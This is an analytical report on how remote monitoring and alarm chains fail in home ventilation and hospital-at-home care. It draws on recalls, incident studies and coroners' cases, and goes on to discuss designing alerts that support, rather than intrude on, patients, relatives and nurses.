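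Ventilator alarms have had more varied faults. The FDA's *Philips Respironics, Inc. Recalls Trilogy Evo Continuous Ventilators* covers 90,905 devices in the United States, of a type used both at home and in hospital. From March 2024, Philips told customers to update the software because it could raise a false "Battery Depleted" or "Loss of Power" alarm. The FDA's *Ventilator Software Correction*, which describes a further update that July, adds that this fault could also stop ventilation. A carer who dismissed the alarm as a nuisance could therefore have missed a real loss of ventilation. The July update also corrected errors in several other alarms, including the blocked-airway alarm, and changed the threshold of a technical alarm to eliminate nuisance alarms. The FDA counted nine injuries and one death across all the listed problems.

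In March 2026 the obstruction alarm needed another correction. According to the FDA's *Ventilator Correction*, it could be late by up to four breaths in some modes, although the standards require it within two breaths or five seconds. At 15 breaths a minute, four breaths take 16 seconds. The notice also describes a measurement fault in which certain nebulisers, which turn liquid medicine into a mist, could make the ventilator deliver less air than the carer had set, with no change on the screen. A remote clinic or an AI model that relied on the ventilator's data could also be misled. A separate oximeter on the patient's finger might reveal the problem. Philips had reported three serious injuries and no deaths from these issues.

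People may not respond even when an alarm works. After problems with repaired units of another Philips ventilator, the Trilogy 100, Australia's device regulator (the TGA) raised a concern that some patients were not following their treatment plan when alarms sounded. The TGA did not give a reason, but alert fatigue is one possible explanation.

Faults can also persist after someone has reported them. Patient Safety Learning's *Prevention of future deaths report* (2024) describes Anoush Summers, a frail 77-year-old in London who lived alone and wore a wrist alarm to call for help. Someone reported on 6 January 2024 that the alarm was broken, but nobody repaired or replaced it. She fell on 11 January, a carer found her the next day, and she died of hypothermia on 14 January. She was using ordinary telecare, but a broken gateway or sensor could leave a hospital-at-home patient just as isolated.

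### What goes wrong in home ventilation

Home intensive care depends heavily on what the person in the room knows and does. In *Causes of adverse events in home mechanical ventilation*, Lipprandt, Liedtke and colleagues (2022) studied such events in Germany, which has no established system for reporting them. They interviewed two experienced nursing managers who also trained nurses, then gave a questionnaire to 11 nurses, five from a home intensive care service and six from hospital units that wean patients off ventilators. They combined the answers with treatment guidelines in a root-cause diagram, which groups possible causes of an incident under headings such as patient, task, equipment, team and education.

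The critical incidents the nurses reported happened most often when they moved or repositioned a patient, changed the tracheostomy tube or suctioned the airway. The nurses considered the greatest dangers to be a tube coming out, a blocked tube and aspiration, in which food, fluid or vomit enters the lungs. The managers also listed device faults, power cuts and caregivers falling asleep at night.

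Lipprandt and colleagues treat alarms mainly as signals that the nurse has to interpret. A high-pressure alarm can mean a blocked airway, which may need suction, while a low-pressure alarm can mean that the tube has come out. The researchers want nurses to learn the alarm types and manufacturers to make alarms easier to understand. The nurses asked for checklists, simpler documentation and reminders for tasks such as changing the ventilator tubing.

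The impressions of 11 nurses are useful evidence about what kinds of things go wrong, but they cannot establish how often. All the participants worked for partners in a project developing technology to prevent emergencies in home ventilation, which may have influenced their answers. The question asking them to rank dangerous activities also left out tube changes and ventilator settings. For a rough idea of how often devices are to blame, Lipprandt and colleagues cite an older study of 189 reported events. Device faults caused 39% of them, and caregivers' actions, such as using equipment improperly, caused the rest.

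*Analysis of paediatric long-term ventilation incidents in the community* (Nawaz, Page and colleagues, 2019) covers a larger set of incidents in England and Wales. The researchers searched the national reporting system for events between 2013 and 2017 and found 220 that involved ventilated children or tracheostomy care outside hospital. The table shows some of the problems they counted, and one incident could involve several.

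| Problem | Number |
|---|---|
| Tracheostomy tube came out or moved | 21 |
| Protocol not followed correctly | 15 |
| Faulty suction machine | 14 |
| Tracheostomy tube of the wrong size | 12 |
| Staff asleep while caring for the child | 9 |
| No staff available | 6 |
| Alarm did not sound when it should have | 4 |
| Faulty ventilator | 4 |
| Faulty oxygen saturation monitor | 2 |

In 89 incidents the reporter clearly stated that the child came to harm. The most common outcome in this group was an emergency or unplanned tube change (37 incidents), and two children needed resuscitation. In the other 131, the reporter described only potential harm or mentioned none.

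Nawaz and colleagues identified 50 contributory factors. Twelve concerned the design or supply of equipment, 12 the organisation of care, 10 the patient, 10 staff performance, four the family and two the surroundings. For example, one reporter found that tubes of different lengths came in very similar boxes. A family whose humidifier failed out of hours called the hospital that kept the spare, but staff could not find it. Most reports gave no contributory factor, so these numbers are a poor guide to which causes matter most.

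The reports also greatly understate how often things go wrong. The 220 incidents amount to 44 a year, and Nawaz and colleagues cite an estimate of 1,500 children on home ventilation in the UK in 2015. That is roughly one report per child every 34 years, which is implausibly low for children whose tubes and suction machines need attention every day. Parents rarely report incidents to the system, and it may not cover private agencies. Alarm failures may be particularly likely to go unreported, because nobody notices that an alarm has failed to sound unless something else reveals the problem.

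A carer may also not know what an alarm means. Nawaz and colleagues cite a survey of parents and nurses in which 63% did not know about the alarms for a dislodged tube and 52% did not understand high-pressure alarms.

Coroners' investigations cover fewer cases, but in more depth. In England and Wales, a coroner who sees a risk of further deaths must write to those who could prevent them. *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (Brown, 2022) describes the death of Asher Sinclair, a three-year-old who depended on a ventilator and needed two carers at all times. On 3 October 2019 he was alone with one nurse when his tracheostomy tube came out. She did not follow the emergency procedure or use the full kit in the room, and her first aid failed because she had not secured his airway. Paramedics arrived more than nine minutes later, and he died on 8 October.

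The nurse knew that Asher was in danger, so a better alert would probably not have saved him. However, he had often had one carer instead of two before, and the organisations responsible had not dealt with earlier near misses or his parents' concerns. The coroner found that neglect by the care agency, the commissioners and the nurse contributed to his death. Software that compared the staff rota with the care plan could have shown how often the second carer was missing, though somebody would still have had to act on that information.

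The emergency service can also be too slow. Walker (2025), in *William Puplett*, reports that a 78-year-old man woke with a blocked tracheostomy tube and had no working suction unit at home. His heart stopped after 74 minutes, and the ambulance arrived after 99. The coroner asked the organisation responsible for the questions that emergency dispatchers ask to add one about whether such callers have suction equipment and someone who can use it. If they lack either, the call should get the most urgent response.

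### Deaths linked to virtual wards

*Isaac Arrowsmith* (Davies, 2026) describes how a patient can miss out on monitoring. Isaac Arrowsmith was 19 and had a blood condition that raised his risk of clots. On 31 December 2025 he went to hospital in Macclesfield, coughing up blood. Staff sent him home and planned for the respiratory virtual ward to follow him up within 48 hours, but nobody made the referral. If they had, the ward would have turned him down and he would have been admitted to hospital. He returned to hospital that evening, left on 1 January without having seen a consultant, and died on 2 January after getting worse at home.

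The coroner concluded that the missing referral and the misunderstanding about who was suitable caused or contributed to his death. She did not conclude the same about the doctors' failure to consider a clot properly, because the evidence did not show that this had probably made a difference. The hospital trust had not noticed the missing referral in its own review, and it came to light only during the inquest. If local reviews do not find failures this basic, national totals of reported incidents will not include them either.

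The second virtual ward case concerns access to records. Suzanne Eccles, aged 72, died in March 2024 of complications after lung cancer surgery. In her last days she was a virtual ward patient and also attended the emergency department. Morris (2024), the coroner, warned in *Suzanne Eccles* that emergency staff had no easy way to see the virtual ward's records. Morris did not find that this caused Eccles's death, but it could cause another, because a virtual ward alert is of little use to an emergency doctor who cannot see it.

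Neither coroner mentions a fault in alert software. This is only weak evidence that such faults are rare, since an inquest may not examine whether software should have sent an alert.

### Warnings from safety organisations

*HaH (Hospital at Home)*, a 2026 safety alert from the Academic Medical Center Patient Safety Organization in Boston, is based on four meetings of doctors, nurses, pharmacists and managers, not on a count of incidents. The participants chose three areas of risk: outside suppliers, the selection of patients, and medication. Alert software is not one of the three, but it depends on outside suppliers. The group warns that suppliers may not be equipped to provide care around the clock, and recommends backup systems and a separate escalation policy for each supplier. A hospital-at-home nurse should therefore know whom to call if the readings stop overnight.

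The group also warns against reading too much into a low rate of transfers back to hospital. A programme with no transfers may be choosing patients who are too well to need it.

ECRI, an American non-profit organisation that investigates medical technology, gives AI a much more prominent place. Its *Artificial intelligence tops 2025 health technology hazards list* puts AI-enabled health technology first and home-care patients' unmet need for technology support second. Its *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026* (2026) puts the misuse of AI chatbots first and a sudden loss of access to electronic systems second. Such a loss could cut a hospital-at-home team off from every patient it monitors remotely.

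These rankings reflect the judgement of ECRI's experts about what needs attention now, and they take account of publicity as well as severity and frequency. They are not evidence that AI causes more harm than other technology. ECRI's advice on chatbots has a firmer basis because it tested language models and found that some of them recommended products, or ways of using products, that could injure patients or staff.

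Recall notices that fail to reach people who use diabetes devices at home rank fourth on the 2026 list. ECRI's *Missed Recall Warnings* explains that contact details go out of date, spam filters catch messages and doctors may not know which device a patient bought from another supplier. A technician can collect faulty monitors from a ward, but a patient at home may have to find the serial number, understand the notice and install the update.

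### Where the chain broke

The table sorts these failures by where they occurred between the patient and the person who should have helped. For each point, it shows how software might help and what new risk AI could bring.

| Link | Example | How software could help | Risk that AI could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not measured | Isaac Arrowsmith never reached the virtual ward | Check the discharge list against the patients who are sending data | Estimates that hide missing readings |
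| Not flagged | A ventilator's obstruction alarm was up to four breaths late | Detect patterns that a single limit misses | Misses that nobody can explain |
| Not delivered | Philips's software did not route events to technicians | Count events at each step and send test alerts | Another filter that can fail silently |
| Not heard | A glucose receiver's speaker failed, or a carer was asleep | Call a second person if nobody responds | Carers who trust silence and check less often |
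| Not acted on | A nurse did not follow the procedure for a dislodged tube | Explain the alarm and the first steps to take | Fluent but wrong instructions |

Better prediction models would mainly help with deterioration that the software fails to flag, and few of the incidents here involved such failures. In the Philips case, the algorithm had identified arrhythmias that the doctors never heard about, so a more accurate algorithm would not have been enough. But incident reports probably understate failures to flag, because when a patient gets worse without an alert, staff may not think to report the software. Alarm records are better evidence of these failures. In the Amsterdam study, the original thresholds gave an early alarm for only 39% of adverse events.

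A calculation with invented numbers shows why the other links matter. Suppose the software flags 80% of deteriorations, and each of the other four links works 95% of the time. If the failures are independent, the right action follows in 65% of deteriorations. A model that flags 90% would raise this to 73%. Keeping the old model and making each of the other links 99% reliable would raise it to 77%.

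An AI filter between the software and the nurse adds a sixth link. If it holds back 5% of real alerts, the original 65% falls to 62%, unless having fewer alerts makes the nurse more likely to respond. A nurse who already acts on 95% of alerts would have to act on every alert that gets through to make up for those the filter removes. If alert fatigue has reduced the nurse's response rate to 80%, the filter does more good than harm if the rate then rises above about 84%.

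## Supportive and intrusive feedback at home

An accurate alert can still frighten a patient, wake a relative unnecessarily or embarrass a nurse in front of the family. People who tire of a monitoring system can turn down the volume or stop using the sensor, and then they miss the alerts they need.

Feedback is supportive when it helps the recipient act and the recipient accepts it as help. It is intrusive when it disturbs, alarms, corrects or exposes the recipient more than it helps. The same message can be either, depending on who receives it and when.

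Researchers have studied these reactions mainly through interviews, workshops and surveys. These methods can show how people react and what reasons they give, but a study with a dozen participants cannot show how common a reaction is. People may also respond differently to a real alarm at night than they say they would when asked to imagine one. No experiments seem to have compared different wordings, voices or timings of alerts in the homes of ventilated patients.

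### The patient

Interviews with ventilated patients have focused more on their equipment and the move home than on messages from software. Ewers and Lehmann (2022), in *The Devices Themselves Aren’t the Problem*, interviewed 27 home-ventilated patients and nine relatives in Germany, who found the equipment generally reliable. Staudacher (2023), in *Toward a safe home*, concluded that the move home succeeds when people gain trust, build expertise and have a dependable network around them. A patient's reaction to an alert probably depends on the same things, above all on whether someone comes when it sounds.

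Many people with a tracheostomy cannot speak, and some are too weak to press a button. They hear every alarm in the room but have to wait for someone else to respond. If an alert is spoken, visitors also hear about the patient's secretions or breathing. The care team could ask the patient beforehand whether they want to hear the reason for an alert, only a sound, or nothing unless they are in danger.

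In hospital-at-home, the patient is often alone and may receive alerts directly. "Your oxygen is 88%" gives a frightened person no instructions. A more supportive message would tell them to sit up, check the clip on their finger and expect a nurse to call within five minutes, provided that one will.

PfleDaKi, a German research project on AI for nursing, held two workshops in 2023 with doctors, nurses, older people, relatives and other informal carers. According to its final report by Lahmann, Raeder and colleagues (2025), *Repositorium zur Datenverwaltung für pflegeunterstützende KI-Anwendungen*, participants wanted individual assessments and recommendations more than absolute values. This makes sense for people who do not know what a normal value is. But an assessment can be wrong, and a patient who sees only "all fine" cannot tell if the reading behind it is six hours old. Patients should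 therefore be able to see the number and the time of the reading with one tap.

Patients also differ in how much they want to know. Some find a monitor reassuring, while others keep checking the numbers and become more anxious. Kostick-Quenet, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Stakeholder Perspectives on Humanistic Implementation of Computer Perception in Healthcare*, propose that the patient and clinician agree on a "personalized roadmap" in advance. It sets out what the system will monitor, how and when it will share feedback, which values call for action, and what to do when the software's conclusion conflicts with the patient's own experience.

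The proposal comes from 102 interviews about software that infers mood and behaviour from phones and wearables. The patients were adolescents, most of them with conditions such as autism or anxiety, and nobody in the study tried a roadmap. Still, an agreement about conflicting evidence would be useful in hospital-at-home. For example, a patient who feels breathless while the screen shows 96% oxygen saturation should know that they can call anyway.

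### The relative

Relatives of ventilated patients often watch over them whether or not an alarm sounds. *The experience of family caregivers of ventilator-assisted individuals* (Wasilewski, Kokorelias and colleagues, 2022) analyses weekly online chats from a Canadian peer-support programme in late 2018. One participant could not go further than the hall outside the patient's room, because a mucus plug might block his breathing. Others said they stayed alert even when paid carers were there, because many of these carers knew little about ventilators. One compared managing nurses and support workers to parenting. Another wrote that a health official had told her to be available around the clock, and asked how she was supposed to set boundaries.

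Only nine people took part in the chats: four caregivers and five trained mentors with experience of the same kind of care. Participants wrote about boundaries and stress, but these were among the topics the researchers had set. Another four caregivers joined the programme but not the chats, and they may have had the least time.

An alarm could help the person keeping watch in the hall a great deal, but only if they trusted it enough to go and sit in the kitchen. Frequent false alarms prevent that. Even an accurate alarm adds little if it only prompts them to keep watching.

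Software can also give relatives duties they never agreed to. In *I see myself as part of the team*, Schaepe and Ewers (2018) interviewed 15 relatives of home-ventilated patients in two regions of Germany and found that the relatives worked constantly to keep the patient safe. Schaepe and Ewers concluded that professionals should treat relatives as partners and let them choose their role in care and safety. A monitoring system that sends alerts to a daughter's phone by default puts her on call without her consent.

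Liedtke and Langanke (2020), in *Lebensqualität von pflegenden Angehörigen heimbeatmeter Patienten und die Rolle normativ abgeleiteter Abwägungsprozesse*, asked relatives more directly about monitoring. They held ten interviews of about an hour each in and around Rostock and Oldenburg in 2019. The relatives valued technology that brought immediate help in an emergency or allowed them to leave the house. They found it a burden when it meant extra work or they did not understand it, and they found alarms a strain when they could not tell what the sound meant. One person felt very safe because the devices beep as soon as anything is wrong, while another distrusted them because the people who make them can make mistakes.

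Liedtke and Langanke distinguish between felt safety and actual safety. In their account, relatives weigh a system's usefulness against the loss of privacy by how safe it makes them feel, and this feeling drops as soon as they notice an intrusion. Liedtke and Langanke suggest training to bring felt safety closer to actual safety. Felt safety matters because relatives can't sleep without it, but it is a poor guide to how well a system works, since they may feel very safe with a monitor that has silently failed.

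The largest study of what relatives want from alerts concerns a different group, people caring for an older person with cognitive impairment who lives alone, usually a parent. In *Communicating Care*, Sharma, Braakman-Jansen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 464 of these informal caregivers in the Netherlands and interviewed ten of them. The researchers described sensors that could monitor the person at home and asked when, how and to whom the system should send information. The table compares the most common answers for a fall with those for unrest at night.

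| | Fall (115 people) | Unrest at night (59 people) |
|---|---|---|
| How serious | Emergency (85%) | Acute, but not an emergency (61%) |
| When | At once (50%), or after a few minutes if the person does not get up (44%) | At times the caregiver has set (56%), or not at all (37%) |
| How | Phone call or voicemail (40%), text message (31%) | Caregiver looks it up (38%), notification (37%) |
| Content | Sensor data (42%), interpreted data (42%) | Sensor data (41%), interpretation with suggestions (27%) |

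In the interviews, caregivers preferred to hear about a restless night the next morning, unless their parent had left the house. One said that a message every night about nothing serious would stop them sleeping too. In the survey, 64% accepted an alert about agitation at any time, whereas the interviewees did not want one at night. Respondents who chose "any time" may not have been thinking about the middle of the night.

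The percentages do not apply directly to home intensive care. These caregivers lived apart from the person they cared for, already used a digital care platform, and were imagining a system they did not have. Some of the researchers work for the company that runs the platform. When asked what should happen if the main caregiver did not respond to a fall alert within five minutes, 56% wanted the system to contact professional carers. A person whose ventilator has come loose could die within those five minutes. The same caregivers wanted an emergency handled quite differently from a bad night, and that finding probably does apply to home intensive care.

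Sharma and colleagues also asked about days when nothing goes wrong. On those days, 49% of respondents wanted the system to send no information to anyone. One interviewee said, "If I don't get a message, then I assume that it's going well." Doctors could make the same assumption about the missing heart-rhythm alerts in the Philips case. Other caregivers liked the idea of one positive message at the end of the day. This message could also show that the system is working, as long as the software sends it only after checking that readings have come in all day.

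### The nurse in someone else's home

A home nurse is responsible for the patient's safety but has limited authority in the patient's home. Dybwik, Nielsen and Brinchmann (2011) held focus groups with 34 community health workers in Norway for *Home mechanical ventilation and specialised health care in the community*. The workers felt caught "between a rock and a hard place" in their dealings with hospitals, families and patients. Moradian, Nourozi and colleagues (2015) interviewed seven nurses and eight relatives of ventilated patients for *Nurse-family conflict beyond the walls of Iranian homes*, and traced conflicts to the nurses' expectations and personal qualities and to the families' beliefs.

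Visiting nurses in Japan knew they could not force safety measures on a patient, according to *Attitudes of home-visiting nurses toward risk management of patient safety incidents*. They might have to accept a risky habit and reduce its danger as far as the patient would allow. A nurse in this position may be unable to do the job without the family's goodwill.

A machine that corrects the nurse aloud can damage that goodwill. On a ward, a senior colleague can correct a nurse in private, but at home the patient and perhaps a relative hear "suctioning required" at the same moment as the nurse. The nurse may have noticed the mucus ten minutes ago and decided to let the patient sleep a little longer, but the decision now looks like an oversight. The nurse may suction at once because that is the easiest way to end the embarrassment, even though suctioning is unpleasant for the patient and can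 injure the airway.

Studies of feedback between people suggest how wording might help. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors in general practice commented on trainee doctors' reasoning in fictitious cases. They used politeness strategies in half of their negative feedback and 15% of their positive feedback, which suggests that they expect criticism to hurt. The experiment did not test whether the softer phrasing helped trainees improve.

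*Discovering shine through feedback seeking*, an interview study of newly qualified nurses in China, reports that negative feedback caused some of them stress and a loss of confidence, which could make them less motivated at work. The researchers recommend giving feedback about a specific problem and delivering it with care. They also warn that feedback can become untrue when colleagues try too hard to protect each other's "face".

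Neither study involved machines or work in a patient's home. If the findings apply to automated messages in the home, a message should describe the patient's condition ("airway pressure rising") and leave out the nurse's supposed failing ("you have not suctioned"). Polite padding, such as an apology for reporting a blocked tube, is unnecessary and takes time to read.

The home-ventilation nurses in the study by Lipprandt and colleagues asked for checklists and reminders, so nurses do not object to prompts in principle. A reminder about the next tube change is useful to a nurse who set it, but it can feel like supervision if it comes from a system that the employer or the family installed.

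Cameras and microphones make home monitoring more intrusive. One relative told Liedtke and Langanke that these devices would make her feel watched and strain the family's relationship with the nurses. The nurses might think the family was checking their work, or the family might feel watched by the nurses. Better data security would not have removed her worry, which was about trust.

Less obvious sensors can have the same effect. The interviews were part of a German project, MeSiB, which planned a "safety box" that would combine readings from the ventilator and a vital-signs monitor with a room sensor that detects how close the carer is to the patient. The room sensor could make alerts much less intrusive, because the software could hold back a mild alert while somebody is already at the bedside. But the sensor could also record every time the nurse left the room.

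Liedtke and Langanke refer to three kinds of privacy that the philosopher Beate Rössler distinguished, and home monitoring can affect all of them. A camera in the bedroom intrudes on local privacy, which concerns a person's own space. An instruction to suction immediately can intrude on decisional privacy, the freedom to make one's own choices. Even if no alert sounds, a stored list of movements affects informational privacy, which concerns who knows what about a person.

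### PfleDaKi and the planned suction alarm

PfleDaKi set out to develop, among other things, an alert for when a ventilated patient needs suctioning. Patients with a tracheostomy often cannot cough up mucus, so a nurse removes it with a thin tube. A good prediction would help both patient and nurse, because mucus can block the airway if suctioning comes too late, and suctioning too often makes the patient suffer unnecessarily.

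Two intensive care doctors discussed the signs that a patient needs suctioning with the project in July 2022. These included falling oxygen saturation, restlessness, chest movements, rising blood pressure and thicker mucus. The need varies from patient to patient and can arise suddenly, as with a mucus plug, or build up slowly. The doctors also mentioned fixed suctioning times as a way to prevent extreme cases.

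Two nursing managers at a second workshop that November described a different practice. Their nurses have no fixed routine for suctioning and judge from experience when a patient needs it. They go on rounds, leave doors open and listen to the patient's breathing. The managers thought continuous monitoring would be most useful for patients who need suctioning but have no tracheostomy.

The managers wanted settings for each patient, a filter for false alarms, and a small device that is easy to use and wipe clean. They wanted alarms to sound only as often as necessary, to avoid overwhelming staff or burdening patients. They also wanted no extra documentation, because nurses already recorded suctioning by hand and found it laborious.

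Participants in the workshops with doctors, nurses, older people and relatives wanted reminders to be audible to other people only in emergencies. They also wanted to be able to switch off sounds in certain situations and to choose which people and institutions could see the data. The notes on privacy record both "no concerns" and fears that burglars or fraudsters could misuse addresses and diagnoses.

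Wishes expressed in a workshop are not always realistic. When the project team asked how often people would be willing to enter a value to improve the AI, one answer for a ventilated patient at home was every ten minutes. That would mean 60 entries in a ten-hour night shift, which is hard to reconcile with the managers' demand for no extra documentation.

The PfleDaKi project required extra documentation from the nurses. Haupt's *Abschlussbericht zum Verbundvorhaben PfleDaKi* describes an app on a bedside tablet in which they recorded each suctioning, along with details such as the time, oxygen saturation and the patient's position. The developers planned to match these entries with readings from sensors and ventilators so that a model could learn what precedes suctioning. The app displayed the time since the last event, and a screen saver limited the disturbance at night. An interface to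 the nurses' documentation software might have spared them some of the double work, but none was implemented during the project.

A model trained this way would learn when nurses suction, which is not quite the same as when patients need it. If a nurse usually suctions before going on a break, the model could learn to predict when breaks happen. If one nurse waits longer than another, the developers cannot tell from the entries which nurse was right. They would need further information, such as how much mucus each suctioning removed, to tell whether it was necessary or a precaution.

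Finding patients was also difficult. Patients had to be using a ventilator from one particular manufacturer, ethical approval came late, and illness and staff shortages caused further delays. Haupt reports that the partners tested all aspects of the system they had developed, but he describes no working suction alarm. He says nurses saw an immediate benefit in a temperature sensor the project had added, which was much simpler than the planned alarm.

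In the part of the project led by the Charité, Berlin's university hospital, Lahmann and colleagues recruited 15 volunteers for laboratory sessions of up to two hours. The volunteers lay, sat, stood, walked on a treadmill and pedalled on an exercise bike while the researchers checked that data transfer worked, which it mostly did. The researchers considered this too little data to train an AI.

They also put door and motion sensors in the homes of six older people for four weeks. The participants averaged 79 years old, five lived alone, and as a group they were fairly comfortable with technology. Together they made three diary entries, including one about a door sensor that had come off. The system did not yet interpret the data or give participants any output, so the test could not show how they would react to its messages. Neither group represented ventilated patients. PfleDaKi is a useful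 source on what people want from an alarm, but it provides no evidence that such an alarm would work.

### What makes a message supportive or intrusive

The urgency of an alert is how quickly harm grows if nobody acts, and it should largely determine the rest of the design. Sharma's caregivers accepted a phone call about a fall but would have hated one about a restless night. A message can wait until morning if the recipient could respond just as well then.

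How an alert is delivered often determines who receives it. A loudspeaker reaches everyone within earshot, while a vibrating wristband reaches one person. Suppose a system produces four alerts a night, and the nurse responds to 95% of them within 30 seconds. If every alert also goes to the phone of the patient's wife, it wakes her four times a night. If her phone rings only when the nurse has not responded after 30 seconds, it wakes her about once in five nights. On those occasions she is called 30 seconds later, which is acceptable for mucus that builds up slowly but not for a disconnected tube.

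An alert has to suit what the recipient knows. A beep may be enough for an experienced nurse, but alarms burden relatives who cannot interpret them. Several of Sharma's interviewees wanted a short first message with the option to read more, and one pointed out that some people panic and need to know what to do. A message such as "Tube may be off. Check the connection at the neck" gives the problem and the first step, and takes about three seconds to read.

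People also accept interruptions more easily when they have some control over them. Families could reasonably decide whether mild alerts sound at night, who receives them and whether a voice reads them out, but they should not be able to switch off the ventilator's own disconnection alarm. Every mute should end automatically and be visible on the screen, so that the nurse on the next shift doesn't assume that silence means the patient is stable.

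The least visible factor is whether the system stores the message as a record of the recipient's conduct. A log entry such as "Alert 2.40, response 2.52" could help a team find out why responses are slow, but it could also be used as evidence in a dispute. A nurse who expects it to be used that way has a reason to press "acknowledge" immediately and check the patient afterwards. The log would then show fast responses even though the patient waited as long as before.

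A study of 14 dementia caregivers supports part of this argument. In *CAREMIRROR*, Shi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) showed them a prototype for tracking their own wellbeing and possibly sharing the results with clinicians. The caregivers liked the idea that clinicians would notice their needs if this led to real help. But automatic sharing could make them less candid, and they wanted to control what entered clinical care. Nurses' response times are a different kind of information, and employers have a legitimate interest in them, but the effect on honesty could be similar.

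A monitoring service can reduce this problem by storing the patient's readings separately from any judgement about the carer. It can let the nurse add a reason, such as "checked, asleep, breathing quietly". It should tell nurses and relatives before the first shift what the log contains and who can read it, because people who discover it later will probably assume the worst about its purpose.

### When to insist and when to hold back

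An insistent alert is most justified when a ventilator comes loose from a patient who cannot breathe without it. The patient may have only minutes, and the person who should respond may be asleep, as in some of the English incidents with ventilated children. A discreet vibration might not wake that person, so the alarm should be loud, reach everyone in the home and continue until the patient is breathing again.

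Weighing a miss against a needless alert leads to the same conclusion. If a missed disconnection is 10,000 times as bad as waking the household, the alarm should sound even when the probability of a disconnection is only about 1 in 10,000. Taking politeness and privacy into account doesn't change this threshold much.

The case for restraint is strongest when it is also based on safety. A relative who has slept badly for months is slower to wake and more likely to make mistakes with the tube. Feeling watched may lead a family to unplug the camera or a nurse to leave a job that is already hard to fill. These harms build up over years and don't appear in any alarm log. The rule above leaves them out if the only harm it includes for a needless alert is one night's disturbance.

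Keeping mild alerts quiet also makes the loud ones more effective. Suppose the loud alarm in a bedroom sounds 20 times a week, and once a year it is for a life-threatening disconnection. That is about one alarm in 1,000, so the family will learn to expect a loose sensor. If the system sends 19 of those 20 weekly alerts quietly to the nurse, the loud alarm sounds once a week and about one in 50 is for a disconnection, which gives the family much better reason to respond quickly.

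The two cases therefore conflict less than they seem to, at least for events that are clearly urgent or clearly harmless. Alerts are harder to handle for events in between, such as a build-up of mucus, which is usually routine but can turn into a blocked airway. The software cannot reliably distinguish the two.

### One alert at 2.40 in the morning

A man with advanced muscle disease is asleep on a ventilator, which delivers a set volume of air through a tube in his windpipe. His wife is asleep in the next room, and a nurse sits at a desk near his bed. For ten minutes the ventilator has needed more and more pressure to deliver each breath, and his oxygen saturation has slipped from 96% to 93%. Mucus is a likely cause, but he may have turned his head and bent the tubing. The table shows three versions of an alert about this.

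| | Loudspeaker | Nurse's wristband | Morning summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | "Warning. Suctioning overdue." | "Airway pressure rising for 10 minutes. Oxygen 96% to 93%. Check for mucus or bent tubing." | "Airway pressure rose at 2.40. Oxygen fell to 93%." |
| Recipient | Everyone in the home | The nurse | The nurse, and the wife if she wants it |
| If nobody responds | Repeats every minute | Sounds aloud after two minutes, then rings the wife's phone | Nothing further happens |
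| Stored record | "Nurse late" | Readings, time of the check and the nurse's reason | Readings only |

The loudspeaker would work even if the nurse had dozed off, but otherwise it does badly. It wakes two people who can't help, and "overdue" implies a schedule that many nurses don't follow. It also names a treatment before anyone has looked at the patient, and suctioning him will not help if the tubing is bent.

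The wristband message shows the nurse the evidence and leaves the decision to them. The nurse gets up, listens to the patient's breathing, straightens the tubing or suctions, and records which it was with one tap. If the nurse is asleep, two minutes pass before the alarm sounds aloud. That delay is probably tolerable at a saturation of 93%, but the software should skip it if the saturation keeps falling or the pressure jumps.

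The morning summary is the least intrusive of the three versions because it lets everyone sleep, but it is also the least safe on this night, when the patient could be in serious trouble by three o'clock. It would suit a brief dip that had already passed, or information that the wife likes to read in the morning.

The best alert depends on what has happened and who is on duty. If the tube comes off, the alert should go straight to the loudspeaker, with the message changed to "Tube disconnected. Reconnect it now." If the nurse has called in sick and the wife is on duty, a wristband would have to vibrate hard enough to wake her, and the message should take her through the steps one at a time. It is less clear how early it should wake her. Each needless alert would interrupt her sleep, which is a reason to wait for stronger signs, but she would take longer to reach the bed than a nurse who is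 already awake, which is a reason to alert her sooner.

Researchers could test much of this in a simulation without putting a patient at risk. In a mock bedroom with a mannequin on a ventilator and an actor playing the wife, each nurse could receive the loudspeaker and wristband versions in random order, with mucus as the cause in some scenarios and bent tubing in others. The researchers would measure how long the nurse took to look at the patient, how often the nurse suctioned when the tubing was at fault, and which version the nurse would leave switched on at work. Thirty nurses completing four scenarios each would provide 120 responses to compare. A simulation could not reproduce the effects of years of broken sleep on a wife, so the preferred version would still need a trial in real homes that also measured the family's sleep.

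## Alerts in clinicians' work and in the health record

Field studies and staff interviews show how clinicians deal with alerts. Many of the most detailed took place in hospitals, where someone can walk to the bed, so some of their findings do not apply in the home.

### Who sees an alert first

The Mayo Clinic runs its American hospital-at-home programme from a command centre, where doctors, nurses, nurse practitioners and physician assistants manage patients remotely. According to *Patient Characteristics and Outcomes of Acute Pancreatitis Managed in a Hospital-at-Home Program*, one outside company supplies the home equipment, video link and coordination software, another supplies in-home staff, and a third supplies the electronic health record. A command-centre nurse who wants a patient examined in person may therefore depend on an outside company's paramedic.

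The fullest description of alert triage comes from hospital wards. In *Scaling Wireless Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Across an 8-Hospital Health System*, Nguyen, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe their own programme at Houston Methodist in Texas, which covers about 2,700 beds. Patients wear a chest patch that measures heart rate, breathing rate and skin temperature. A technician in a central operations centre reviews each alert and either dismisses it or passes it to a remote intensive care nurse. That nurse tells the bedside nurse or calls the emergency team.

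The technicians dismissed about half of the alerts. This saved the nurses work, but judging whether the dismissals were safe would require counting the patients who deteriorated after a dismissed alert. The result may also depend on which technicians are on duty. *Attitudes Towards Remote Monitoring for Falls Prevention*, a review of monitoring in hospitals and aged care, reports concerns about overloaded technicians and about overly vigilant ones who frequently sounded alerts.

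The same tiers could work for hospital-at-home, but there is no bedside nurse at the last tier to repeat a measurement. If the patient cannot do it, a relative or paid carer has to. In *Why is implementing remote monitoring in virtual wards (Hospital at Home)*, an English interview study about frail patients, staff said that paid carers were reluctant to do this because their visits were already tightly timed and a reading from a frail person in several layers of clothing could take a few attempts.

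For *The organization of virtual care centers*, Huynen, Peters and van Geffen (2026) interviewed 12 staff at three Dutch monitoring centres. At one, a nurse estimated that nurses forwarded about 20% of alerts to a specialist, and they often settled urgent questions by phone. Another centre, which serves several hospitals, has a front office for non-medical problems, such as trouble installing the app.

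The largest of the three centres had 23,000 patients and the equivalent of 50 full-time staff, or 460 patients per full-time worker. This ratio is possible because many of the patients have long-term conditions and need little attention on most days. At the rate of the Boston threshold alarms, 460 hospital-at-home patients would set off about one alarm a minute, day and night.

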